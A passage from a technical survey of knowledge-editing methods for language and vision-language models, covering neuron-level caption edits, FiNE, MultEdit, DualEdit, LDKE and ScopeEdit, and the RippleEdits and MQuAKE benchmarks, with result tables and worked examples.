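In the example, the first neuron would stop at a length of about 0.94, no matter how many more steps followed. The penalty in the paper's algorithm has no square. The instructions for the published code, in Pan, Cao and colleagues' *MM Neurons*, explain how to find neurons but not how to edit them, so they don't show which penalty produced the results.

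Under both versions, plain gradient descent moves each output vector along the line from the old word to the new one. The loss contains no probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether the new word has become the most likely output. It also has no term to limit the edit's effect on other images, whereas ROME uses the key covariance to limit how much the outputs for ordinary keys change.

### Edited captions

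Both models originally described one photograph as a white cat sleeping in a tree. Pan and colleagues replaced "cat" with five other words.

| New word | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | the same as LLaVA |
| clock | "a clock clockwise", then a clock on a tree and a clock in one | a white clock sleeping in a tree |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump |
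| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree |
| computer | a white computer mouse resting on a tree branch | a white computer sleeping in a tree |

Every caption contains the new word and none contains "cat". Some of the other words changed too, because a language model chooses each word based on the preceding ones. After "iPhone", "lying" or "sitting" fits better than "sleeping". Several captions still kept words that don't fit, such as the one that describes a computer as sleeping.

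The edit seems to replace the name rather than the model's information about the picture. The monkey is still white and asleep, like the cat. If the model had represented the animal as a monkey, it might have described it differently, but short captions aren't enough to tell, and the team used the same prompt, which requested a brief description, in all its experiments. They didn't ask the edited model what the animal eats or how many legs it has.

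LLaVA's "clock" caption is ungrammatical and repeats the word three times. A likely cause is that the edit was too strong, since the search doesn't stop when the new word becomes the most probable. If the edited neurons are still active after the first "clock", they keep raising the probability of the same word.

In a second example, the team edited LLaVA on one photograph to replace "bird" with either "cat" or "horse", then tested the edited model on two other photographs.

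| Photograph | Original caption | After "cat" edit | After "horse" edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for the edit | A bird walking on a beach | A cat walking on a beach | A horse on a beach, enjoying the waves |
| Another bird | A bird, possibly a pigeon, in a puddle on a city street | A cat sitting in a puddle | A horse in a pond, surrounded by leaves |
| No bird | A river with a waterfall and a rocky cliff | Unchanged | Unchanged |

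The edit carried over to a different bird in a different setting, and the river caption did not change at all. In the horse caption, the scene also changed, from a puddle on a city street to a pond with leaves.

### Why the river caption didn't change

Editing an output vector doesn't alter the neuron's activation for a given state. As a first approximation, the activation on a new image therefore determines how much of the edit the model applies there. Let $k_i'$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on the new image. Ignoring later layers and normalization, the new word's score relative to the old word's rises by

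$$\sum_i k_i'\,c_i, \qquad c_i = \Delta w_i\cdot(v_1-v_0)$$

The factor $c_i$ is the same for every image. Suppose the edit changed five neurons, each with $c_i=2$. The activations in the table are invented.

| Photograph | Activation of each neuron | Rise in the new word's relative score |
|---|---|---|
| The edited cat | 1.5 | 15 |
| A dog | 0.6 | 6 |
| A river | 0.02 | 0.2 |

If "cat" led "monkey" by 10 points on the first photograph, the edit puts "monkey" ahead by 5. On the river photograph, the edit raises "monkey" relative to "cat" by 0.2 points, which almost never matters. "Monkey" gains even less on "river", because part of the 0.2 comes from lowering the score of "cat". If the unembedding vectors for "cat" and "monkey" have equal length, the score of "monkey" rises by only 0.1 points.

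The protection fails when the edited neurons are active for another reason. One of the top three neurons for "church" in LLaVA favoured "religious", "religion" and "Catholic". An edit that replaces "church" with another word would probably alter this neuron too, and could change captions of priests or monasteries. In the invented example, "monkey" gains about 3 points on the dog photograph and will replace "dog" if it was behind by less than that.

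The same arithmetic limits how well the edit generalizes. If the neurons activate at only 0.6 on another photograph of a cat, the relative rise is 6, which is too small to overcome a lead of 10. A stronger edit would correct the caption for that photograph but make errors on photographs of dogs more likely. ROME has a similar trade-off, but its effect depends on how much the whole key overlaps with the edited key rather than on a few activations.

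This kind of edit also can't correct one mistaken caption without affecting others. If a model calls a fox a cat, its cat neurons are active on that image, and pushing them toward "fox" would make the model call real cats foxes too. Pan and colleagues suggest using their method to remove sensitive words and to reduce hallucinations, which are descriptions of things that aren't in the image. The method suits the first use much better, because there the editor wants the word gone from every caption.

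The edit may also change responses to prompts without images, because the edited neurons belong to the language model and a written question about cats could activate them. The linear estimate of the edit's effect can be inaccurate, because later layers process the altered state and can strengthen or weaken the effect. This is less of a problem for an edit close to the last layer than for one in the middle of the model.

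### Evidence from a few examples

The example captions in the main text and appendix show that the edit can work, but not how often, because the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed. Its four numerical measures all describe the selected neurons rather than the success of edits. The team chose five neurons by trial and used that number "for most images", which suggests that some images needed a different number.

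The test on unrelated images is also easy because a river has little in common with a bird, just as a random question has little in common with an edited fact. Photographs of aeroplanes, butterflies or a bird's nest would be harder cases, similar to the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact. Researchers have since built benchmarks with such controls for facts about images.

The authors state several limits. The edit replaces one token with another, but many words consist of several tokens. The authors considered only feed-forward neurons, although attention may also help identify what is in an image, and they scored each neuron separately instead of studying how neurons work together. The original experiments covered two models, and the code for the version published in 2024 supports a third, mPLUG-Owl2.

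*Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* proposes a different way to find such neurons, one that distinguishes knowledge tied to text from knowledge tied to images. It also uses the results for editing. Haowen Pan and Yixin Cao, two members of the captioning team, later worked with others to apply the contribution score to text.

### FiNE: a neuron edit for facts

*Precise Localization of Memories* introduces Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing (FiNE), which uses the contribution score to change facts in text-only models. FiNE handles answers of any length by ranking neurons separately for each token of the old answer and combining the lists. It typically selects about 20 neurons per fact, most of them in the higher layers.

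The top-ranked neurons are often plausible. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, GPT-J's top neuron favoured "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai", and LLaMA-2's favoured "India" and "Indian".

FiNE doesn't push these neurons along a fixed line. It searches for a separate change to each output vector by running the edited model and minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{edit} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{pen}$$

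The first term falls as the new answer becomes more probable. The second keeps the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt close to the original ones. The third penalises repeating the answer immediately after giving it, the kind of fault seen in LLaVA's "clock" caption. Because the loss uses the model's actual output, it accounts for later layers and normalization. FiNE also does not edit the last few layers, since changing them tends to damage the text.

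Pan and colleagues tested FiNE on KnowEdit, a collection of editing datasets. The table shows results for its counterfactual Wikidata facts. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. "Aliases" tests the new fact under another name for the subject, and "reasoning" tests its consequences. Locality is the share of the subject's other properties that the edit left unchanged. Fluency falls when text is repetitive. All columns except fluency are percentages.

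| Model and editor | Edit success | Aliases | Reasoning | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2-7B**, unedited | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.2 | – | 583.3 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 35.1 | 49.1 | 577.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 561.9 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 41.5 | 92.6 | 542.3 |
| **LLaMA-3-8B**, unedited | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.8 | – | 607.1 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 34.5 | 41.9 | 591.4 |
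| MEMIT | 99.1 | 72.6 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 570.1 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 38.3 | 90.5 | 567.1 |

FiNE's largest gain is in locality. ROME's key doesn't include the relation, so changing a person's job can also change their birthplace. After an edit that made the actress Jean Smart a cello teacher, LLaMA-2 gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic with ROME and Hungary with MEMIT, but still gave Seattle with FiNE. FiNE selects neurons at the end of the prompt, where the model has already processed the relation.

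This benchmark barely tests for the opposite side effect, in which an edit changes answers about other subjects. At most 0.9% of the locality prompts in the three datasets used replaced the edited subject with another. Neurons that produce "India" for Pooja Hegde are probably active for many other Indian citizens too, just as the bird neurons were active for a second bird. An edit could therefore change the answers about those people, even with a locality score of over 90%.

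The high locality also does not come mainly from finding the right neurons. Pan and colleagues repeated the edits on randomly chosen neurons, using the same search.

| Model | Edit success, chosen → random | Aliases, chosen → random | Locality, chosen → random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 → 85.6 | 90.6 → 60.8 | 84.2 → 85.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 99.9 → 98.9 | 89.8 → 73.9 | 92.6 → 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100.0 → 100.0 | 89.6 → 79.0 | 90.5 → 84.1 |

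On both LLaMA models, edits to random neurons succeeded almost every time, which is further evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Locality also stayed far above ROME's. Choosing the neurons mattered most for aliases, where random edits scored 11 to 30 points lower. Choosing neurons well seems to help the new fact carry over to other wordings, while most of the protection for unrelated facts comes from another part of the procedure, perhaps the small number of vectors it changes.

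Selecting more neurons generally improved scores on aliases and reasoning but slightly lowered locality. Excluding the last layers from editing had a larger effect. When FiNE could edit those layers, fluency on LLaMA-2 fell to 408 and locality to 75.5%. Even with them excluded, all three models produced more repetitive text after editing with FiNE than with ROME.

FiNE changed about 97,000 weights in LLaMA-2, compared with 45 million for ROME, and ran roughly four to six times as fast as ROME and MEMIT at full numerical precision. It has no special mechanism for large batches of edits. On GPT-J, it still worked with up to 800 facts, though less well than with one, and came close to MEMIT on aliases and reasoning. ROME already performed badly with 100 facts.

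## Correcting facts in vision-language models

Correcting a fact calls for a narrower change than pushing a captioner's cat neurons toward "monkey", which changes the word for every cat it describes. Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of the Space Needle and asks which city the building is in, and the model answers "Toronto". An edit should make it answer "Seattle", even if the user rewords the question or shows another photograph of the Space Needle. The model should still answer "Toronto" for a photograph of Toronto's CN Tower.

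The model may have made the error because it mistook the Space Needle for the CN Tower, or because it recognised the building but recalled the wrong city. In the first case, its answers to written questions about the Space Needle may already be right. An edit request contains only the image, the question and the new answer, so it doesn't show which step went wrong.

### Two kinds of generalization and two of locality

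A vision-language model takes an image $v$ and a question $q$, so researchers test each input separately. The conditions below follow *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Here $f$ is the original model, $f_e$ is the edited one and $o^*$ is the new answer. The example is the Space Needle correction.

| Measure | Condition | Test after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual generalization | $f_e(v, q') = o^*$ | Same photograph, "Where would I find this tower?" | Seattle |
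| Visual generalization | $f_e(v', q) = o^*$ | Another photograph of the Space Needle, same question | Seattle |
| Textual locality | $f_e(\emptyset, u) = f(\emptyset, u)$ | No image, "Who wrote Hamlet?" | Same as before |
| Multimodal locality | $f_e(w, u) = f(w, u)$ | Photograph of a pastry, "What flavour is this?" | Same as before |

Here $w$ and $u$ are an image and a question unrelated to the edit. The definition does not specify how unrelated they must be. The pastry is an easy test, while the CN Tower, or a question about the weather in the edited photograph, would be much harder.

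### Three benchmarks

*Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMEdit, a benchmark that researchers still use. It has two parts, E-VQA for questions about images and E-IC for image captions. Cheng and colleagues adapted existing editors to multimodal models and called their effect "barely satisfactory".

VLKEB (2024) added a test of portability. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* that VLKEB's portability questions come from a knowledge graph around the edited entity. After the Space Needle edit, one such question might be which state the building is in. VLKEB also includes sequences of edits.

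*MMKE-Bench* (2025) describes knowledge in free-form text instead of short triples. It covers three types of edit, and its tests of single and sequential editing showed limitations in existing methods.

### Where models recall facts about images

ROME depends on a key that represents the subject, but in a question like "Which city is this building in?" the subject appears only in the picture. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) looked for where the model connects the question to the picture. They studied LLaVA-7B and a multimodal version of the small model Phi-2, using 9,700 questions about images.

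Ordinary causal tracing, which adds noise to the vectors of a few subject tokens in a text prompt, failed on LLaVA. The model represents an image as 576 visual tokens. After adding noise to all of them and to the phrase "this building", the team couldn't recover the answer even by restoring ten layers at once.

They therefore corrupted the question instead. The clean run paired a photograph of the Space Needle with the original question. The corrupted run replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the image to answer. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, layer by layer, and measured how much this restored the probability of "Seattle".

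In LLaVA, the feed-forward layers with large effects were layers 1 to 4. In Vicuna-7B, a text-only model with the same language backbone, they were layers 4 to 7 on text versions of the same questions. Restoring one layer produced an effect in LLaVA, while Vicuna required restoring five at once. Questions that added a written condition, such as the year of a film, involved both early and middle layers, and effects appeared only when at least six were restored together.

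Basu and colleagues also measured how much attention passed between tokens, which suggests a route for the information:

1. The first attention layer brings information from about the last 36 visual tokens to the end of the phrase "this building".
2. The early feed-forward layers process it there.
3. Attention in layers 16 and 17 carries the result to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

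The last step resembles recall in text-only models. The evidence for the first and third steps is correlational, since the team measured attention without blocking it. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) blocked attention and found that image information enters the question's tokens in the lower-to-middle layers in two stages, first broadly and then more selectively, so some of the transfer probably happens after the first attention layer.

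The word-replacement test also can't detect recall that happens within the visual tokens. LLaVA places these tokens before the question, so changing the question's words doesn't change their states, and any recall there is the same in both runs.

### MultEdit: a relative of ROME

Basu and colleagues tested their account with an editor, MultEdit, which changes the second feed-forward matrix of one early layer. The key comes from the last token of the visual phrase, "building" in the example, and gradient descent finds the value $z$, as in ROME. The new matrix then solves

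$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W k - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat W - W\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and writing $r = z - Wk$ for the residual gives

$$\hat W = W + \frac{r\,k^T}{\lambda + k^T k}$$

This is MEMIT's update for one fact, with the key covariance $C$ replaced by a multiple of the identity matrix. MultEdit therefore keeps the weight change small, whereas ROME and MEMIT keep the change in the layer's outputs on ordinary text small. In ROME's two-dimensional example, MultEdit's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$ would give almost the same result as the update without $C$. MultEdit also has no KL term to preserve the subject's other properties.

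The team corrected LLaVA's wrong answers to roughly 450 questions about well-known people, places and companies. They also inserted facts about rare landmarks, such as which country an island is in.

| Test | Well-known subjects | Rare landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, edited question | 0.82 (0.07 before) | 0.83 |
| Probability of the right answer, reworded question | 0.76 | 0.79 |
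| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning on the well-known subjects, and it lost less accuracy than fine-tuning when inserting facts about landmarks. Editing worked best at layer 2. Editing also worked at middle and late layers, though less well, and Basu and colleagues compare this with Hase and colleagues' result for text models.

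These tests don't cover other photographs of the same subject. The unrelated questions came from other datasets, so they don't test the edited question on a different building. By layer 2, the word "building" has attended to the image very little, so its keys for two different towers could be quite similar.

### DualEdit: two adapters and a gate

DualEdit leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds modules that rewrite its internal states. Shi and colleagues first tested how sensitive LLaVA-1.5 was to noise at each layer, and found that the pattern differed between text and visual tokens. They therefore placed one adapter (a small trained attention module) at layer 16 for text tokens and another at layer 19 for visual tokens.

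Each adapter compares the current states $H$ with stored states $H_e$ from the edit example at the same layer:

$$\hat H = \mathrm{softmax}\big((HW_1)(H_eW_2)^T\big)\,H_eW_3$$

The softmax gives more weight to the stored states that match best, so the output is a weighted mixture of transformed states from the edit example. This mixture steers the model toward the new answer. Each adapter has its own three trainable matrices.

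Applied to every input, the adapters would also change unrelated answers. A gate prevents this by comparing the last token's state on the current input with its state on the edit example:

$$\mathrm{sim} = \frac{h_e\cdot h}{\|h_e\|\,\|h\|}$$

Both adapters are active if the similarity exceeds a threshold; otherwise, the original model produces the output. Shi and colleagues chose the last token because the similarity of ordinary text or visual states didn't separate related from unrelated inputs.

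The DualEdit paper compares its method with nine other editors on BLIP2-OPT-2.7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. KE works much like MEND, IKE puts examples of edits in the prompt, and LTE trains the model to follow editing instructions. SERAC keeps edits in a memory and sends questions relevant to them to a separate model. VisEdit, the only other one designed for vision-language models, changes only visual states. The comparison does not include ROME or MEMIT. The table gives percentages for LLaVA on E-VQA.

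| Editor | Edit success | Textual generalization | Visual generalization | Textual locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision | 31.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuning, language | 31.8 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 99.9 | 92.0 |
| KE | 85.9 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 93.6 | 73.1 |
| IKE | 91.4 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 60.2 | 51.1 |
| SERAC | 82.5 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 100.0 | 57.5 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 81.1 |
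| T-Patcher | 38.7 | 36.3 | 31.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 |
| LTE | 94.2 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 83.8 | 81.7 |
| VisEdit | 95.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| DualEdit | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

DualEdit also had the highest average in the other three settings, and VisEdit came second each time. The table shows how the scores change from VisEdit to DualEdit.

| Model and dataset | Edit success | Textual generalization | Visual generalization | Textual locality | Multimodal locality |
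|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, E-VQA | 97.3 → 98.3 | 96.6 → 97.9 | 97.0 → 98.1 | 100 → 100 | 84.9 → 99.9 |
| BLIP2, E-IC | 95.2 → 96.9 | 95.0 → 96.7 | 94.2 → 96.3 | 100 → 100 | 93.1 → 100 |
| LLaVA, E-IC | 95.1 → 96.8 | 94.9 → 96.5 | 94.4 → 96.2 | 100 → 100 | 95.2 → 99.7 |

Most of the gain is in multimodal locality, and it comes from the gate. With BLIP2 on E-VQA, removing the gate lowered multimodal locality from 99.9% to 72.0% but did not change edit success. Having two adapters mattered less on this dataset. With the gate in place, the text adapter alone averaged 98.5% over the five measures, compared with 98.8% for both adapters. Captions depended more on the visual adapter, which averaged 96.2% alone, compared with 88.7% for the text adapter alone and 98.0% for both.

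Edits to visual states have perfect textual locality because a question without an image has no visual tokens for the visual adapter to change.

Layer tests by Shi and colleagues add a caution to Basu and colleagues' case for early layers. With ungated adapters at layers 1 and 2 of BLIP2, edit success on E-VQA was 93.5%, but multimodal locality was only 31.3%. With the adapters at layers 16 and 19, edit success was 98.3% and locality was 72.0%. Adapters and weight edits may behave differently, but early edits can succeed on the edited question while changing many other answers.

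### LDKE: choosing layers from one forward pass

LDKE, the method in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, changes feed-forward weights and adds a module that decides when to use them. It also chooses the layers separately for each edit. In one run of the original model, it takes the last prompt token's state just before and just after each feed-forward layer. It applies the unembedding matrix to both states and compares the probabilities of the new answer $y_e$:

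$$c_l = \log P_{\text{after}}^{(l)}(y_e) - \log P_{\text{before}}^{(l)}(y_e)$$

LDKE edits the layers with the highest scores. Because the score uses logarithms, it measures relative change. A layer that raises the probability from 1% to 3% scores 1.10, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% scores 0.29. Calculating the scores took under 5 milliseconds per edit on BLIP2, compared with more than six minutes for causal tracing.

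LDKE limits its candidate layers to the upper half of the model, far from layers 1 to 4, where Basu and colleagues found effects. However, they found those effects at the phrase that refers to the image, while LDKE measures the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. LDKE's score also tracks direct effects on the output, which Guo and colleagues had argued against using to choose layers.

A trained network based on MEND then produces changes $\Delta W$ to both feed-forward matrices of the chosen layers. The model keeps its original weights as well, and a router chooses between the two versions for each input:

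$$W_{\text{final}} = W + g\,\Delta W, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if similarity} \ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

LDKE's router, like DualEdit's gate, compares the last token's state with that of the edit example. But LDKE first passes both states through a small network trained to give related questions similar representations and unrelated questions different ones, even when the unrelated questions are about the same image.

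LDKE needs this extra step because the simpler gate does not reliably separate related from unrelated questions about the edited image. On BLIP2, the raw last-token states of ordinary unrelated inputs had an average similarity of 17% to the edit example, so a threshold easily excludes them. But the average was 68% for unrelated questions about the edited image, close to the 75% for related questions. LDKE's network lowered the average to 30% for these unrelated questions but only to 70% for related ones. DualEdit's near-perfect locality therefore probably depends on the unrelated inputs being easy to exclude.

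The LDKE team tested this case on FGVEdit, a dataset with both related and unrelated questions about each edited image. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of related questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of unrelated questions whose answers did not change. MSCKE extends SERAC with a classifier that uses both image and text.

| Editor | BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | Gemma3-4B | InternVL3.5-8B |
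|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language | 12.6 / 35.9 | 28.0 / 23.4 | 26.0 / 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning, vision | 8.7 / 24.4 | 4.0 / 7.9 | 21.0 / 4.9 |
| IKE | 16.0 / 24.2 | 20.2 / 30.7 | 22.5 / 23.2 |
| VisEdit | 53.9 / 47.8 | 51.1 / 43.3 | 64.4 / 16.3 |
| MEND | 59.0 / 71.6 | 47.0 / 62.8 | 70.9 / 19.8 |
| MSCKE | 53.7 / 69.5 | 51.0 / 16.3 | 69.0 / 12.1 |
| LDKE | 61.1 / 86.2 | 53.2 / 65.2 | 73.3 / 23.5 |

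LDKE did best on both measures in all three models. On the standard measures, it scored 95% to 97% for edit success, 91% to 97% for accuracy on reworded questions, and 100% for textual locality. But on InternVL3.5, the newest of the three, it still changed more than three-quarters of the answers to unrelated questions about the edited image.

Choosing layers for each edit helped modestly. Without the router, accuracy on related questions was 70.9% with edits to the last three layers, 75.0% with edits to layers chosen by causal tracing, and 76.3% with edits to layers chosen by LDKE. The paper labels this comparison Gemma3, but the results are probably from InternVL3.5, because the scores for the last three layers are identical to MEND's on that model.

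When used to edit Gemma3 and InternVL3.5 on VLKEB, LDKE scored at least 96% on edit success and both kinds of generalization, and at least 99% on both kinds of locality. Its portability scores were much lower.

| Editor | Portability, Gemma3 | Portability, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuning, vision | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| IKE | 43.9 | 13.7 |
| MEND | 37.7 | 9.1 |
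| VisEdit | 33.4 | 10.9 |
| MSCKE | 33.3 | 1.4 |
| LDKE | 45.2 | 18.6 |

LDKE also fails after only ten edits in a row, by which point its edit success, generalization and portability have fallen to nearly zero. The researchers attribute this to the MEND-style network, which learned to edit the original weights and becomes less suitable as each edit moves the model away from them. LiveEdit, which adds a small module for each edit and selects the relevant ones for each input, stayed stable through 100 edits.

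### How far an edit should reach

Li and colleagues studied how successful edits affect other inputs. They edited LLaVA-1.5 with M-ORE, an earlier editor designed for long sequences, and kept only the edits that gave the right answer to the original question. Of these, 62.2% also carried over to reworded questions and other images without disturbing unrelated inputs. Another 28.6% didn't carry over well enough, 7.2% affected unrelated inputs, and 2.0% had both problems. Measuring edit success alone would have missed all of these failures, though their exact shares depend on the cutoffs (80% for generalization and 95% for locality).

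How far an edit should reach also depends on the knowledge being corrected, which can concern one building or a whole class of buildings. Li and colleagues note that a successful edit doesn't guarantee the right reach, and they cite M2Edit (2025), a method for editing multimodal knowledge at several levels of granularity, as support.

Their own method, ScopeEdit, changes weights in the last seven layers and in the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. It builds on M-ORE's recursive update. With $g_t$ as the gradient for the current edit and $\eta$ as the learning rate, the basic rule is

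$$\Delta W_t = -\eta\, g_t P_{t-1}, \qquad P_{t-1} = (I + C_{t-1})^{-1}$$

The matrix $C_{t-1}$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over keys from earlier edits and a few unrelated inputs. It resembles ROME's key covariance, which uses keys from ordinary text instead. If $C_{t-1}$ has a value of 9 along some direction, the new edit's step in that direction is a tenth of its normal size, so the edit is less likely to overwrite earlier ones.

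The method is recursive because it computes each $P$ from the previous one, without storing old edits or inverting a matrix. For a new key $z$, projected into a fixed smaller space, the update is

$$P_t = P_{t-1} - \frac{P_{t-1}zz^TP_{t-1}}{1+z^TP_{t-1}z}$$

The cost therefore stays constant, at about 0.93 seconds per edit on LLaVA.

ScopeEdit splits each weight change in the language layers into two parts. The first is always active and stores the correction. The second helps the correction carry over between text and images, and a gate strengthens this part when the edit's text and image keys point in similar directions and have similar lengths. The gate acts only while ScopeEdit writes the edit, and afterwards the changed weights apply to every input. DualEdit and LDKE instead turn edits on or off for each new input.

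After 100 caption edits to LLaVA, removing the gate raised visual generalization from 86.5% to 89.8% but lowered textual locality from 98.2% to 95.0%.

The next table shows LLaVA's scores on VLKEB after one edit and after 100. Li and colleagues define locality by how little the model's whole output distribution shifts, so these figures aren't directly comparable with LDKE's.

| Editor | Edit success | Textual generalization | Visual generalization | Textual locality | Multimodal locality | Portability |
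|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language | 99.9 → 72.3 | 99.3 → 65.9 | 99.8 → 68.3 | 87.0 → 57.0 | 30.4 → 11.8 | 30.7 → 28.9 |
| SERAC | 98.6 → 98.6 | 97.5 → 70.3 | 98.6 → 98.6 | 100 → 100 | 1.9 → 1.9 | 41.5 → 41.1 |
| M-ORE | 94.6 → 93.3 | 87.4 → 87.2 | 91.3 → 90.5 | 87.4 → 84.4 | 57.3 → 51.5 | 60.8 → 60.6 |
| ScopeEdit | 100 → 94.5 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 99.1 → 91.4 | 87.1 → 84.2 | 53.1 → 51.2 | 60.4 → 60.7 |

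M-ORE and ScopeEdit perform far better than fine-tuning but differ little from each other here. Their multimodal locality is low from the first edit, so the accumulation of edits isn't the main cause. On E-VQA, ScopeEdit's multimodal locality was 91.4% after 100 edits, which again suggests that MMEdit's unrelated inputs are easier to protect.

MEND's edit success on E-VQA, by contrast, fell from 95.5% after one edit to 1.1% after 100. Repeated edits cause a similar collapse in text models. Li and colleagues found that MEND's successive weight changes pointed in increasingly similar directions, so new edits interfered with old ones. ScopeEdit's changes stayed nearly independent of each other.

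Visual generalization declined most on newer models. On captions with Qwen3-VL, it fell from 92.3% after one edit to 73.8% after 100 with ScopeEdit, and from 92.3% to 65.4% with M-ORE. The models edited with each method still gave the new answer to more than 90% of the original prompts.

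## What a single edit leaves unchanged or changes by accident

Even one successful edit can have the wrong effect on other facts. Suppose an edit makes a model name Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The model should now also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. However, it may fail to name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and it may name a different mother for Prince.

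### Six questions about one edit

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built around cases like this. Of its six types of question, the first four in the table test consequences of the edit, and the last two test facts that the edit should leave unchanged.

| Type | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
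|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
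| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The team generated the questions from Wikidata, with 19 to 27 per edit on average. Of the edits, 2,000 insert recent true facts, 1,000 insert false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 insert false facts about popular subjects. The team scored only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so a wrong answer can't be due to a failed edit or a gap in the model's knowledge.

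ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average accuracies between 38% and 66% across models and subsets. Those averages include subject aliasing, where accuracy never fell below 86.8%. Four of the other types were much harder, as these results for GPT-2 XL show (in percent, averaged over the three subsets).

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
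| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Popular subjects have more facts that depend on the edited one, and the logical consequences of editing them were harder to update. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

Cohen and colleagues compared these editors with a baseline that changes no weights and instead puts the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, the baseline beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA-7B. For popular subjects, LLaMA's accuracy with the baseline was 57.2% on logical generalization and 78.0% on relation specificity, compared with 22.0% and 20.6% with ROME. But GPT-3 with the baseline answered only 31.0% of the logical questions about popular subjects correctly,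 partly because it often declined to answer.

When an edited model gets a question wrong, it usually doesn't give the original answer. In a sample of 200 errors by LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave the original answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5%.

### Questions that need several facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of two to four facts. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and the answer is Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

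Each case has three wordings of the question and up to four edits, and the model passes if it answers any wording correctly. The team kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall individually. The table gives percentages. "All single facts" is the share of cases in which the model could recall every fact in the chain separately. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt had the model write out its reasoning.

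| Model and editor | Edited facts recalled | All single facts | Multi-fact question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J**, unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| **Vicuna-7B**, unedited | – | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
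| MEMIT | 95.8 | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every fact it needed in 91.3% of cases but combined them correctly in only 7.0%. The unedited models were scored on the original answers, so their scores measure how well each model combines facts it learned in training.

Scores are also low when the inserted facts are true. Zhong and colleagues tested 1,868 questions affected by real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact into GPT-J, but the edited model answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly. Before editing, it answered 34.3% of the original questions correctly.

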